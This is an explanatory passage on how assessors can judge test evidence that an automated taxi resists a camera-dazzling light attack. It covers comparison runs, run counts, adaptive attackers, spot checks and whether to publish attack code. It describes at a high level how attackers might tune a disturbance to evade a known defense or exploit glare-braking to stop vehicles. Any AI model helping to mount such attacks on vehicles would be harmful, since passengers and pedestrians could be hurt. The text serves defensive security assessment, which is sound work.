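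The six-part description doesn't cover the attack itself, so the assessor must also ask whether the testers used a real light, calculated its effect from measurements or assumed the effect. If they compared the rig with another test, that test needs the same description. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify these reference tests separately and don't assume that one with more physical parts gives stronger evidence. For example, a track test with a real car would be a poor reference for the light's effect if the testers didn't shine a light at the car.

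The version numbers should cover the driving software, the simulator and the attack code. R155 requires manufacturers to report any change that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then ask for a new test report. But the regulation defines a type by the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of its electronics and external connections, so two taxis with different object detectors might count as the same type. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI in vehicles that would remove the need to re-approve every model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Someone would still have to decide whether old attack results apply to the updated model.

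#### Comparison runs and the strength of the attack

The maker should test the taxi with and without the pedestrian, each with and without the light. If the taxi also stops at an empty crossing, it may be following a map or braking because the image is too bright, so the test doesn't show that it detected anyone. Braking for glare could be a sensible defense, but the maker would have to claim it as one, and an attacker could use it to stop taxis at will.

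For the attack model, engineers would shine the light at a real camera from different distances and angles and record the images. They should use some of the recordings to build the model and the rest to check it, a step missing from the mirror experiment. They also need to show that the attack can work, for example by repeating the runs with the defense switched off. If the unprotected taxi also stops every time, the light may be too weak to test the defense.

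#### How many runs?

The claim allows a failure rate of up to 5%. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%. The chance of seeing at most $k$ failures in $n$ independent runs is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\;0.95^{\,n-i}$$

To support the claim with 95% confidence, the maker needs enough runs to bring this chance to 5% or less. That takes 59 runs if none fails, 93 if one fails and 124 if two fail. The maker has to choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will pass unsafe taxis too often. The runs should also vary as real approaches do, for example in the pedestrian's clothing and the attacker's aim.

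#### An attacker who knows the defense

Suppose the taxi switches from its camera to its LiDAR when the image gets too bright. An ordinary test with a strong light would trigger the switch, and the taxi would stop. An attacker who knew the rule might look for a weaker disturbance that disrupts the detector without triggering the switch. The redesigned stop-sign attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues showed how much such knowledge can matter.

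A separate team should therefore receive a full description of the defense, a fixed amount of time and permission to change the attack. The maker then measures the best attack in new runs, because the runs used to select it would exaggerate its success. If the team finds no successful attack, the report should state how long it tried and what it knew. "No success in four weeks with full knowledge of the defense" is more useful to an assessor than "resistant".

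R155 deals with new attacks mainly after approval. Manufacturers must monitor for them, check whether their defenses still work, and report to the authority at least once a year. This is valuable, but it means an attacker may be the first to try an obvious variation.

#### Which runs to repeat physically

Repeating every simulated run on a track would defeat the purpose of the simulator, so the choice of spot checks is important. Suppose the simulated taxi stops in all 200 tested scenarios, but the real one would hit the pedestrian in ten of them. If the assessor picks ten scenarios at random and repeats them with a dummy, the chance of including at least one of the bad ones is

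$$1-\binom{190}{10}\bigg/\binom{200}{10}\approx 41\%$$

The assessor is much more likely to find a bad scenario by checking those in which the simulated taxi came closest to the pedestrian. Suppose eight of the ten bad scenarios are among the 20 closest. Ten checks chosen at random from those 20 would include at least one bad scenario more than 99.9% of the time. The assessor should also repeat a few scenarios in which the taxi stayed well clear of the pedestrian, in case the simulator leaves out an effect entirely and makes a dangerous situation look safe.

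A manufacturer that chooses its own test scenarios could pick ones it knows will go well. An April 2026 proposal from the engineering organization SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for evidence on them. Assessors could also vary the tests to check that the evidence was representative. Both powers would be useful for assessing protection against attacks, although the proposal concerns automated driving in general.

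If a spot check contradicts the simulator, the maker first has to find the cause, because the same error may affect the other 199 scenarios. The assessor shouldn't just average the results.

#### What the result leaves out

Finally, the maker should list the conditions it did not test. For the taxi, these might include rain, a dirty lens, higher speeds, two lights at once and a simultaneous attack on the LiDAR. Even if the other evidence is satisfactory, the result applies to only one vehicle configuration, and an estimate for the fleet needs more data.

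### Should researchers publish attack code and rig designs?

An assessor can ask a manufacturer for all of this evidence, but outsiders have only what researchers and companies publish. Under R155, authorities are to keep a manufacturer's trade secrets confidential, and they exchange approval documents through the secure database. A taxi passenger therefore has no obvious way to find out which attacks the manufacturer tested.

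Publishing attack code lets other researchers find errors they couldn't find without it. Without the code for the mirror attack, for example, outsiders can't tell why its printed formulas and reported point counts disagree. Missing code also slows later research. Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild three attacks before testing production cars. With shared code, researchers can test every new defense against the same attacks, and a claim of resistance becomes more credible when many independent teams have tried to break the defense.

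Rig designs are useful for similar reasons. If others know how an attack node connects to the bus and how much delay it adds, they can recognize a result caused by the rig itself. They can also build a copy and test whether the result holds on different equipment.

The case for withholding attack code is strongest when many vehicles are vulnerable and repairs are slow. A year after the Jeep recall, many vehicles still lacked the update, so a working exploit published then could have endangered their owners. A sensor flaw may be even harder to repair than a software flaw if the only remedy is new hardware. Published code also reduces the skill an attacker needs. Manufacturers have commercial reasons for secrecy too, since a detailed rig design can reveal how their ECUs communicate.

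Withholding information about a flaw also harms safety, because skilled attackers may find the flaw anyway, while other manufacturers that use the same part don't know to check it. Early publication of the CAN XL flaws gave the standard's authors a chance to correct them.

A reasonable compromise is to set different disclosure rules for different materials. Researchers can usually publish rig designs, software versions, test scenarios and raw results as soon as they have removed the manufacturer's secrets. They can often publish attack models too. For example, a formula for how many LiDAR points a laser removes lets others repeat the simulation but doesn't explain how to build the laser device. Researchers should give working exploits against cars on the road to the manufacturer and the assessor first, and publish them only after most of the vehicles have received a fix.

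This division doesn't work for every attack. With an altered stop sign, the image file that other researchers need for a simulation is also the file an attacker would print. Researchers could share that file only with identified laboratories, or publish a pattern that works on an open model but not on any known production car. However, shared files can leak, and patterns sometimes transfer to other models.

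Reproducing a test years later also requires software that still runs. R155 requires the approval documents, and any further material that the authority inspected, to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. It doesn't require anyone to keep the testbed working. A manufacturer that had used the SVL simulator could still show its reports today, but it might be unable to repeat the runs because the simulator's cloud service has shut down. An assessor could prevent this by asking for an archived copy of the complete simulation that works without an outside server.
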